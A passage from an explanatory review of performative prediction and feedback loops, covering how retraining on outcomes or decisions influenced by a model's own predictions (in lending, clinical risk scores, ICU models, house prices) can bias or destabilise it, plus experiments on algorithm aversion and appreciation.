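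One of their examples, restated for the bank, shows the difference. Suppose there are two equally common types of borrower. If the bank stated a 50% risk for everyone, 70% of type A and 30% of type B would default. Each 10-point change in the stated risk moves the default rate 2 points in the same direction. Repeated retraining then raises the stated risk for type A from 50% to 70%, 74%, 74.8% and finally 75%, and 75% of them do default. Type B ends at 25%. This stable model is calibrated and has a squared error of 0.1875. The bank could get a slightly lower error, 0.183, by stating 83% and 17%. These figures are too extreme, since the default rates would be 77% and 23%, but they push the default rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. This second model is optimal in the sense that it minimizes error, even though it causes more type A borrowers to default.

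Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. Strong convexity is the minimum curvature of the error as the parameters move away from their best values, so a high value means that the data determine the best model precisely. The smoothness constant is the maximum rate at which the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change. A high constant, despite the name, means a less smooth error, and a small shift in the data can then change the fitted model a lot.

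Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity. If that product is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, or if the error isn't both strongly convex and smooth, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise finds no guarantee of convergence without all three assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an event that never happens if its forecast probability is at least 50% and always happens if it is lower. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. Traffic could behave a little like this if drivers avoid every road with a forecast jam and crowd onto the others.

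Convergence also doesn't show that a model is good unless people respond only weakly to its predictions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when this sensitivity is low. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest error once sensitivity exceeds half the limit for convergence. In that example, retraining converges to the worst model whenever sensitivity is between half the limit and the limit.

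### A risk score that doctors act on

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study a score that doctors use to prevent the very outcome it predicts. In the first year nobody has a score, and the developers fit one to that year's outcomes. Doctors act on it in the second year, and the developers replace it with a score fitted to the second year's outcomes alone. They repeat this every year with new patients. For patients with the same recorded characteristics,

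next score = h(current score)

where h gives the share of these patients who have the outcome when doctors act on the current score. A higher score leads to more treatment and treatment lowers the risk, so h falls as the score rises. It can therefore equal the current score at only one value, the stable point. Liley and colleagues prove that if the slope of h at that point is −1 or steeper, the scores don't settle unless they start exactly there. They end up alternating between two values. If treatment changes little enough with the score, and risk with treatment, the scores converge, landing above and below the stable point in turn.

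For example, suppose 60% of a group would have the outcome without treatment, and doctors reduce the risk by k times the score. Then h(score) = 0.6 − k × score, which has a slope of −k.

| Year of use | Score, k = 0.5 | Observed risk | Score, k = 1 | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.4125 | 0 | 0.6 |
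| Long run | 0.4 | 0.4 | alternates | alternates |

At k = 0.5, the scores settle at 0.4. At k = 1, the doctors prevent every case in the first year, so the developers conclude that these patients are at no risk. The next year, the doctors treat none of them, and 60% fall ill.

The value of k depends on how well the treatment works and how often doctors act on the score. If acting on the score lowers a patient's risk by the full score, k = 0.5 means doctors act for half the patients and k = 1 means they act for all of them. Greater reliance can therefore make the process unstable even when the treatment works and doctors make no mistakes. Stability also becomes less useful well before k reaches 1. At k = 0.9, each update removes only a tenth of the distance to the stable point, so 35% of the distance remains after ten yearly updates.

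The stable score of 0.4 is calibrated, because 40% of the patients have the outcome. But 40% is the risk for patients who get as much treatment as a score of 0.4 prompts. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment, and so doesn't treat, underestimates the risk by 20 percentage points. Liley and colleagues describe such scores as predicting "their own effect".

The patients would also have been healthier if the developers had never updated the first score. A permanent score of 0.6 keeps the risk at 0.3 when k is 0.5, compared with 0.4 after retraining. When k is 1, it keeps the risk at 0, compared with an average of 0.3 after retraining. But keeping the first score requires more treatment, which a hospital may not be able to afford. Liley and colleagues show that even with a limited budget, retraining doesn't generally converge to the scores that prevent the most cases.

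In another of their examples, retraining makes a better statistical method look worse. A crude score with only two risk levels is off by 0.124 on average. A logistic regression, which lets risk vary smoothly, would be off by 0.056 if nobody acted on the crude score. Once doctors do act on it, the regression fitted to the resulting data is off by 0.197. A hospital might then go back to the crude score, even though the treatment, not the regression, caused the loss of accuracy.

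### What retraining converges to

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a similar recursion in which feedback can also be positive. A video platform, for instance, may show a video to more people because it predicts that they will watch it for a long time. In his basic model the average outcome equals a "stable signal", which does not depend on the model, plus a feedback coefficient times the prediction. In the risk-score example the signal is 0.6 and the feedback is −k. Retraining converges if the feedback is between −1 and 1, and the prediction settles at

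stable signal / (1 − feedback)

Developers can make retraining converge under stronger feedback by adding a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of δ, retraining converges if the feedback k lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. If k and δ are both 1, a score that starts at 0.6 moves to 0, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.225 in successive rounds of retraining and eventually settles at 0.2. The penalty stops the scores from swinging between extremes, but when doctors act on a score of 0.2, the observed risk is 0.4, twice the score.

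Hardt argues that the penalized predictions keep the direction of the signal, meaning that they are all too low or too high by the same factor. A hospital could then rank its patients correctly, but this requires equal feedback for everyone. Suppose one group has an untreated risk of 0.6 and doctors respond strongly to its scores (k = 0.9), while another has an untreated risk of 0.45 and doctors respond weakly (k = 0.2). Without a penalty, the scores settle at about 0.32 and 0.375, so the group with the lower untreated risk gets the higher score.

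Hardt also shows how to recover the untreated risk from three successive scores. When k is 0.5, the first three scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.45. The score falls by 0.3 and then rises by half as much, so k is 0.5. The untreated risk is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.6. The method works even when the scores would never converge, but it fails if users change how much they rely on the model between updates. If k rises from 0.5 to 0.75 after the first update, the third score is 0.375, and the same calculation gives a k of 0.25 and an untreated risk of 0.45. The developer would conclude that doctors respond less than before when they actually respond more. Hardt acknowledges that this method can't identify effects that vary over time without further assumptions.

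### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A hospital that never retrains its model can still misjudge how well it works, because acting on the model's predictions changes the outcomes used to evaluate it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if these work, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated this effect with a published model based on health records. As doctors treated more of the patients with positive predictions, and the treatment worked more often, the measured AUROC fell sharply even though the model's underlying ability to predict had not changed.

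The opposite happens when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds an accurate model of six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

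Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. If the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the fast-growing group, the AUROC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because survival now differs more between the groups. The hospital would see better discrimination while patients were dying sooner. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such harm could occur without extreme treatment effects. Whether a higher AUROC is a bad sign depends on the earlier policy. If nobody had received radiotherapy before, treating the patients with good forecasts could raise the AUROC by helping them live longer.

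A calibration check would reveal the change in this example, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model used to decide who gets treated is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. This is because the same forecasts can match the outcomes in both periods only if the outcomes have not changed. So calibration after deployment, which a hospital would normally welcome, can mean that the model has made no difference to patients.

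The proof assumes a simple setting with two groups of patients, an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, and a model that is not retrained. Retraining can hide a harmful change by restoring calibration. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. Doctors offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a chance of at least 10%. Without it the transplant patients die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. The new forecast is calibrated, but nobody finds out whether improvements in ECMO would have saved them.

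Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated how large these effects could be by simulating the use of models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in two health systems. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classifies, after one round of retraining. Gotkine (2023), in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, reports that the researchers held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model correctly predicts, at 90%. The loss of specificity therefore means more false alarms for the same number of deaths correctly predicted.

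Vaid and colleagues also found that using one model can spoil the data for another. When they built the mortality model after a model for acute kidney injury was in use, it lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital can therefore have this problem even with a model it has never retrained. The figures depend on how the simulation represents doctors' responses, so they show what could happen in intensive care rather than what has happened.

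### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank learns whether borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call such data selective labels. They also occur in medicine, because a hospital learns the final diagnosis only of patients it tests. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can fail badly even if the forecasts change nobody's behaviour.

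In their example, 90% of applicants are of one type and 10% of another, and all of them would repay. The bank's simple model can raise the forecast for the rarer type only by lowering it for the common type. With complete data, the best version of the model gives everyone the same forecast, and the bank lends to them all. But if the first model favours the rarer type even slightly, the bank lends only to that type, and every loan is repaid. Retraining on those loans makes the model favour that type as strongly as its settings allow. Retraining again changes nothing, so the model is stable, and the bank keeps refusing 90% of its applicants.

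Valdrighi and colleagues suggest using what the bank knows about refused applicants, such as a range within which their chance of repayment must lie. The developer fits the model to the observed outcomes of accepted applicants and to a pessimistic estimate of the error on refused ones. For a common type of model, they prove that each update stays within a certain distance of the update that complete data would give. This limit is proportional to the average width of the range, with the width counted as zero for accepted applicants. If the bank refuses 40% of applicants and knows their chance of repayment to within a range of 20 points, the average is 0.08. If it knows nothing about them, the average is 0.4 and the limit is five times as large. In a lending simulation, the method did nearly as well as retraining on complete data. But the method depends on the range being right, and the bank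 can't check that without lending to some of the people it would refuse.

### Remedies and their costs

When a model's forecasts stop matching outcomes, the patients may have changed or the doctors may have acted on the forecasts. Retraining helps if the patients have changed but can do harm if the doctors acted on the forecasts. Liley and colleagues point out that telling these two causes apart usually requires observing patients more often. As a first step, Vaid recommends in Medical Xpress (2023) that health systems track which people a model's predictions have affected.

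A more direct solution is a hold-out group, a random sample of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Their outcomes show the risk without the score's influence, so developers can safely retrain on them. However, these patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. Suppose that, in the earlier example with k = 0.5, a hospital holds out 500 of 10,000 patients and keeps the score at 0.6 for the rest. There would be about 150 more bad outcomes among the 500 than if their doctors had used the score, but the hospital would learn the untreated risk to within about 4 percentage points. A smaller group would harm fewer people but give a less precise estimate.

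Developers can instead model the treatment explicitly and predict a patient's outcome with and without it. A doctor who sees both numbers can't mistake a treated risk of 40% for an untreated one. No patient has to go without a score, but developers need detailed records of who received which treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that without data from randomized trials, these models rest on the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors treat the patients who look sickest to them and don't write down why, the treatment will seem less effective than it is.

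Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the score fixed and updating the treatment rule instead. Since the developers then know exactly what each score led to, they can estimate the treatment's effect and improve the rule each year. But doctors would lose some discretion, and regulators might treat the rule as a medical device.

None of these methods directly shows whether patients are better off because their doctors have the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing this with a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospital units get the model and compare patient outcomes between those with and without it. Such trials are expensive, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that they usually take at least a year, by which time developers may have replaced the model. Saelmans and colleagues found no pragmatic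 randomized trials, meaning trials under ordinary clinical conditions, for any of the 56 models they reviewed.

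## Theory and simulation of models updated on human decisions

A hospital can check a forecast of death against what happened to the patient, but it can often check a diagnosis only against the doctor's conclusion. If the doctor saw a model's suggestion first, developers who retrain the model on her conclusion pass some of the old model's mistakes to the new one.

### Measured error and true error

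Consider an invented example in which doctors and a machine grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 100. For a certain kind of patient, the true grade is 75. Doctors working alone give 80 on average, and the machine gives 60. Doctors who see the machine's grade put a weight a on it, so

recorded grade = (1 − a) × 80 + a × 60

If a is 0.2, the doctors record 76, and developers who compare the machine's prediction with that record measure an error of 16. If a is 0.9, the doctors record 62, and the measured error is 2. The machine's true error is 15 in both cases, while the doctors' error rises from 1 to 13. Measured error may therefore fall after a model's release only because people rely on the model more.

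If the developers replace the machine after each round with one that reproduces the recorded grades exactly, each update multiplies the gap between the machine and the unaided doctors by *a*.

| Updates | Machine's grade, a = 0.2 | Machine's grade, a = 0.9 | Machine's grade, a = 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 76 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 63.8 | 62.18 |
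| 3 | 79.84 | 65.4 | 62.198 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 73.0 | 62.2 |
| Long run | 80 | 80 | 62.2 |

With any constant weight below 1, the machine's grade settles at the doctors' own 80, because some of their independent judgement enters the record every time. At a weight of 0.9, it passes the true grade of 75 between the 13th and 14th updates and continues towards 80, because the record doesn't show that 75 is correct.

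If the doctors' reliance rises fast enough, the machine stops early. In the last column its measured error falls from 2 to 0.18 to 0.018 and on toward zero, while its true error stays near 12.8. The general rule follows from multiplying the weights:

final gap = first gap × a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × ...

If every weight is above zero, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum of (1 − a) over all the rounds is finite. In the last column, the sum is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on, or about 0.11. Reliance can approach 100% without meeting this condition. With weights of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit and the machine approaches 80. With weights of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the machine approaches 70.

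Slow correction can look the same as no correction over a realistic number of updates. At a constant weight of 0.99, the machine would eventually reach 80, but only 61.9 after ten updates.

The example also assumes that doctors would still give 80 if they worked alone. Experiments by Glickman and Sharot suggest that people's own judgements can shift toward a biased machine's. Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise. If either happened, the record would contain even less information that could correct the machine.

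### Whether people improve on the model

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, give a more general theory of this process. A firm releases a model, people make decisions with its help, and the firm trains the next model on those decisions. The theory measures the quality of an answer by its closeness to the ground truth, which the firm cannot see. Its central idea is the "collaborative characteristic function", a curve that gives the average quality of people's decisions for each quality of model they might use. The theory assumes that the firm copies the decisions perfectly, so

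quality of next model = quality of decisions made with current model

On a graph with the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of the decisions on the vertical axis, the 45-degree line marks where the two are equal. Where the curve is above the line, people improve on the model, and the next model is better. Where it is below, people do worse than the model would have alone, and the next model is worse. All stable points lie on the line.

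Sühr and colleagues prove that if people never do worse than the model, whatever its quality, then quality never falls from one round to the next and eventually reaches a stable point. Similarly, if people never do better than the model, quality never rises and eventually reaches a stable point. Both proofs work because quality has an upper and a lower limit and the theory ignores differences too small to matter to the firm, so quality can take only a limited number of steps in one direction.

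Neither proposition guarantees that the stable point is good. If people approve every answer from a poor model, the conditions of both propositions are met and the model is stable from the start.

If the curve crosses the line more than once, the final accuracy can depend on the first model. Suppose doctors who use a 70% accurate model are right 70% of the time. With a better or worse model, their accuracy is one and a half times as far from 70% as the model's, in the same direction, but never below 50% or above 90%. A hospital that starts with a 72% accurate model gets decisions that are 73% accurate, then 74.5%, and eventually 90%. A hospital that starts with a 68% accurate model gets decisions that are 67% accurate, then 65.5%, and eventually 50%.

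Neither hospital can tell from its records whether its diagnoses are becoming more or less accurate. The records show that doctors changed some of the model's answers, but not whether the changes were corrections or mistakes. When the process settles, each hospital's model matches its doctors' decisions. Sühr and colleagues therefore recommend having outside experts verify diagnoses or following up patients. In this example, a hundred verified diagnoses would easily distinguish 50% accuracy from 90%, but it would take about a thousand to distinguish 68% from 72% at the start, when the hospital could still avoid the decline.

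A single curve can't fully describe how people respond, because two models of equal quality may be wrong in different ways. In the severity example, a machine that gives 70 and a machine that gives 80 are both off by 5. With a weight of 0.9, doctors who see 70 record 71, which is one point closer to the truth, while doctors who see 80 record 80. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that equally good models can produce different reactions, but they draw the curve as if reactions depended only on quality. They also keep the curve fixed from round to round, so the theory doesn't describe people who come to rely on each new model more than the last.

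The assumption of perfect copying affects where quality settles more than whether it settles. If people improve on a model by 2 points but the next model loses 3 points in training, quality falls by 1 point.

### The knapsack experiment

To measure such a curve, researchers need a task with a known best answer. Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem, in which a person sees 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tries to pack the most valuable selection within a weight limit. A computer can solve it exactly, but people find it hard. The researchers scored each answer as a percentage of the highest possible value. Packing items at random until the knapsack was full scored about 60%.

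The researchers recruited people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Of the 1,408 people who completed the study, they excluded 119 who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, which left 1,289 for the analysis. Each participant had three minutes for each of ten problems and learned their score only at the end. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

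Participants who worked alone under the same pay scheme averaged 90.9%. Those with the worst model averaged 89.4%, nearly 18 points better than the model itself. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant in the direct comparison. In a regression that adjusted for time spent, it was 1.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4. Participants with the best model averaged 92.6%.

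A 20-point improvement in the model therefore raised people's scores by only about 3 points. People relied mostly on their own judgment, so the model could neither hurt nor help them much. On this curve, a firm that released the 72% model would have an 89.4% model after one update, and later updates would bring the model close to 92%.

The researchers treat 92% as a stable point because people improved on the best model by only about half a point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If that improvement is real, quality could continue to rise. They tested no model above 92%, so the data also don't show whether people would make a better model's answers worse. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions, which people working alone found about 20% of the time, people improved on all six models and the curve had no stable point in the range tested.

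Some participants submitted a selection worth less than the model's, even though the screen showed both values side by side. If participants had always submitted the more valuable selection, the whole curve and its stable point would have been higher. With better models, people followed the suggestion more often, but when they didn't, their own answer was more likely to be worse than the model's.

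Bonuses made no detectable difference to scores. All participants earned £2 if they averaged at least 70%, and some could earn a further 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above that. Average scores ranged only from 88.6% with the largest bonus to 90% with the 10-pence bonus, and people with no bonus scored 89.7%. The researchers varied the bonus only among people working without a model, so the experiment can't show whether money would make people check a model's suggestions more carefully.

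The study's main limitation is that none of the six models it tested learned from participants' decisions. Retraining in sequence would have required a new round of participants for every update, so the researchers trained all six on optimal solutions. They later trained other models on the participants' answers and found that the quality of these models spanned the range already tested. However, a model trained on people's decisions may repeat people's mistakes, which the next users would be less likely to notice. Each participant also saw only one model and had no reputation to judge it by. The predicted path to 92% therefore combines results from separate groups of people, none of whom experienced an update.

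### Doctors who accept false alarms

Simulations can run the whole sequence of prediction, decision and retraining, but the programmer has to decide how people behave. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used intensive-care records from 1996 to 2019, with 31,269 samples and a death rate of about 10%, to simulate a model that predicts which patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctor accepts the prediction, the patient receives palliative care instead of treatment and dies. The developers then train the next model on a record that shows a death instead of a survival. The same simulation could describe a doctor who copies a wrong diagnosis into the file.

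After each update, the developers reset the model's cut-off so that it wrongly flags 20% of survivors. But they calculate this rate partly from records that count earlier false alarms as deaths, so they lose control of the true rate. In a simplified version of the process, a model flags 20% of the patients who would survive with treatment, and doctors accept every flag. The next model learns to flag all patients like those flagged, and the new cut-off makes it also flag 20% of the remaining 80% of would-be survivors. Its true false-alarm rate is now 36%, though the developers calculate 20% from the latest records. With further updates, the true rate rises to 49%, then 59%, and approaches 100%.

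If doctors accept only half the flags, the rate in this simplified version rises from 20% to 28%, then 31%, and levels off at 33%. Adam and colleagues likewise found that scepticism greatly reduced the problem. False alarms rose more slowly when doctors followed the model in 50% to 90% of cases and otherwise used their own judgement than when they always followed it. The doctors' own false-alarm rate mattered much less than the model's.

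Partial reliance removes the error in the severity example but not here, because each new cut-off adds more false alarms. Leaving the cut-off unchanged made the problem worse in the simulation. The errors also accumulate in one direction because only false alarms can change the record. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, the patient still dies and the record is correct.

The AUROC does not always reflect this deterioration. With a logistic regression model, false alarms increased and calibration got worse, but the AUROC stayed stable because the patients' ranking hardly changed. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the AUROC did show the harm. Updating the model every year worked much better than never updating it when there was no feedback, but worse when there was feedback.

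False alarms increased most slowly when developers retrained on all the data, including records from before the model's release. Retraining only on the past year was among the worst methods. The old records diluted the errors that the model had introduced into the newer ones. In the hospital-admission simulation in Perth, however, old data made the model slow to adapt to new conditions, so the best choice depends on whether a model has affected the new records.

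Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who adjust their trust to the model's performance. The share of predictions they accepted was 1 minus the model's false-alarm rate on the original, uncorrupted data. This slowed the increase for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but not for random forests. The random forest's cut-off rose so quickly that the model produced fewer false alarms on the original data, so the simulated doctors trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients. Real doctors would rarely know a model's error rate on uncorrupted data, so even the XGBoost result is optimistic.

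Developers can try to remove the affected records before retraining. In these simulations, the best method was to discard the records of every new patient the model had flagged. Discarding a random selection of the excess recorded deaths worked nearly as well. Discarding the cases in which the model was least confident worked worse than random selection, though it sounds more precise. This method assumes that the model's initial probabilities are well calibrated and that the patient population stays the same, and the paper suggests that one or both of these assumptions failed.

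A later paper by the same team, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), calls this process "error amplification". The model's errors enter the labels, updating on those labels reinforces the errors, and the model eventually predicts its own outputs. The paper reports that various learning techniques failed to handle these errors because they are systematic. Mistakes copied from a model recur in the same kinds of cases, so they don't cancel out over many cases as random label mistakes tend to.

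### House prices that follow the estimate

A house's sale price results from people's decisions, which a displayed estimate can influence. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated this with a standard set of Boston house prices. Each simulated user either ignores the model's estimate and pays the original price or chooses a price at random around the estimate. "Usage" is the probability that a user takes account of the estimate. "Adherence" is a multiplier on the random variation around it, so a low value means that people follow the estimate closely. The model retrains at intervals on the most recent prices, some of which its own estimates have influenced.

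When usage was high and prices were close to the model's estimates, its R², the share of variation in recorded prices that it explains, rose toward 1. The test data included prices the model had influenced, so this score is not evidence of nearly perfect prediction. A simple linear model started with a lower score than a more flexible model but overtook it after several rounds. A developer who compared the two on recent data could therefore choose the one whose score had gained more from the feedback.

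The adherence value largely determines whether measured error shrinks or grows. If every user uses the estimate, the variance of prices around it in the next round is roughly the adherence value times the model's last measured squared error. The measured squared error therefore falls by about 70% per round at an adherence of 0.3 and triples each round at an adherence of 3. Neither change shows how far the estimates are from what buyers would have paid without them.

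Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, study the same process by tracking the distribution of the model's measured errors from round to round. They prove that the errors shrink to zero if the distribution stays within a certain kind of envelope that keeps narrowing, and spread out without limit if the envelope keeps widening. The theorem alone does not show which kinds of user behaviour produce which envelope.

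They tested this on two artificial data sets. When all users copied the predictions exactly, measured errors fell toward zero. When all users took account of the predictions but varied widely around them (adherence 3), measured errors grew. With usage at 10% and adherence at 0.9, they hardly changed. Veprikov and colleagues use "error amplification" to mean that measured errors grow. Adam's team uses the term to mean that the model's mistakes become part of the labels, which can make measured errors smaller.

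These simulations fix people's reliance in advance. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) let reliance respond to the algorithm's stated confidence. Their example is the Zestimate, the home value that the property website Zillow displays with a likely range. In their model, sellers use a weighted average of the estimate and their own valuation, and buyers respond in a similar way. The algorithm calculates its confidence from the gap between its estimates and later sale prices.

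Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 if nobody saw an estimate, and the website shows $360,000. If the buyer and seller give the estimate a weight of 15%, the home sells for $394,000, and the measured error is $34,000 instead of $40,000. The algorithm becomes overconfident and displays a narrower range. Buyers and sellers then rely on it more because the range is narrower, so the next sale prices are even closer to the estimates.

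Malik and Manzoor find that, if nobody intervenes, this can continue until people rely completely on the estimates. Sale prices then equal the estimates and the algorithm's stated confidence is at its maximum, but neither the prices nor the confidence has any relation to what homes would be worth without the algorithm. Buyers' preferences keep changing in their model, but the changes no longer affect sale prices, so the algorithm can't learn about them. Sellers may end up worse off than if the algorithm had never existed.

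This result depends on people accepting the stated confidence at face value and on the website not correcting it. If buyers and sellers understood the feedback and adjusted for it, the problem would shrink but not disappear. According to the paper, an error in one home's estimate also fades over time, because people still use other information. As in the severity example, a constant moderate weight lets outside judgement correct the estimate, and the error lasts only if reliance keeps rising.

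Their evidence from Zillow supports the assumptions more than the conclusion. They used changes in the Zestimate caused by algorithm updates to estimate average reliance at 15%, meaning that a $10,000 increase in a displayed estimate raised the expected sale price by $1,500. Reliance also varied with the width of the displayed range. A $10,000 increase in a home's sale price, in turn, raised the estimates of about 25 similar homes by at least $2,000 each. These results show that estimates and prices affect each other, but 15% is far from complete reliance.

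Zillow's average measured error fell from 4.36% in the three months before a major update in June 2021 to 3.41% in the three months after. Yet the average width of the displayed range increased from 22.69% to 24.66%. Malik and Manzoor, who call this evidence anecdotal, suggest that the old algorithm had been overconfident and that Zillow corrected it. That is plausible, but Zillow could also have changed how it calculated the range for another reason.

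They describe several ways for a website to correct the overconfidence, all of which limit how many buyers and sellers see the estimates. Homes sold without a displayed estimate would serve as a hold-out group, but a website that earns money from advertising has little reason to hide a feature that attracts visitors.

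## Experiments on how far people follow machine advice

Experimenters can measure how far people follow a machine's advice, whereas people who simulate hospitals and housing markets have to assume it. In the usual design, participants make an estimate, receive advice and then make a final estimate, so researchers can calculate how much weight they put on the advice. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups and vary one thing between them, such as who supposedly gave the advice or whether participants have seen the adviser make mistakes.

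In earlier experiments with human advisers, people moved only 30% to 35% of the way towards advice from one randomly chosen person. They would usually have done best to move halfway, because the other person is on average as accurate as they are. When a machine is more accurate than the participant, the ideal weight on its advice is more than half, as with the sales model, where it was 0.8.

### Algorithm aversion

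*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) offered people a choice between two forecasters rather than measuring how much weight they gave to advice. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as a business school's admissions officer. They saw eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

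Some participants first made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they had been. Others saw how accurate the model had been, saw both sets of results, or saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten applicants. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

Participants who had seen the model's results chose the model less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than they did. Across the five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, the model was always more accurate than the human forecasters, so rejecting it tended to cost people money. Seeing the results had the same effect when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

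Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. A driver who picks a slow route will shrug it off, but she may stop using a navigation app that picks the same route. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) mentions two possible reasons from later research. People may expect an algorithm to be almost perfect, so any error disappoints them, and they may doubt that it can learn from its mistakes.

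### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite. They gave all participants in a task the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions could be true because the advice was usually an average of many earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

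| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how a stranger would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the weight again, university participants | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Participants gave more weight to advice from the "algorithm" than to advice from people in every task, even when predicting romantic attraction. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected advice from people to get 14 points more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 12 points less.

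"Appreciation" here means only that people discounted the algorithm's advice less than other people's. They still relied on it too little. In the first task, the advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164, so participants should have adopted it almost completely. Someone whose first guess was 143 would have moved to 152 with a weight of 0.45 on the advice and to 149 with a weight of 0.30, both much less accurate than the advice.

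### Why the two results differ

The clearest difference is that nobody in the weight-guessing task saw the algorithm make an error, while the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe appeared after people had watched the model perform. In the control groups of that 2015 study, participants who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human forecaster, so the two sets of findings agree about people with no experience of the algorithm. Logg and colleagues point out this control-group result and complain that later papers often cite the 2015 study as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

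Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 paper, in which people estimate how a US state ranks by number of departing passengers. The 403 participants, who saw no past results, chose between an algorithm's estimate and either their own or another person's. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. Many people are overconfident in their own judgement, so when participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, researchers can mistake this overconfidence for distrust of machines.

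Experiments also differ in whether they measure which forecaster people choose or how much weight people give to advice, though this probably explains less of the conflict. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whether to get advice on the man's weight from an algorithm or from another participant, 39 out of 52 chose the algorithm, so having to choose did not by itself produce aversion.

Expertise had a larger effect. In the last of the experiments, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This does not hold for all professionals. General practitioners assessing cancer risk gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of about 0.54, according to a study cited in the pathology paper discussed below.

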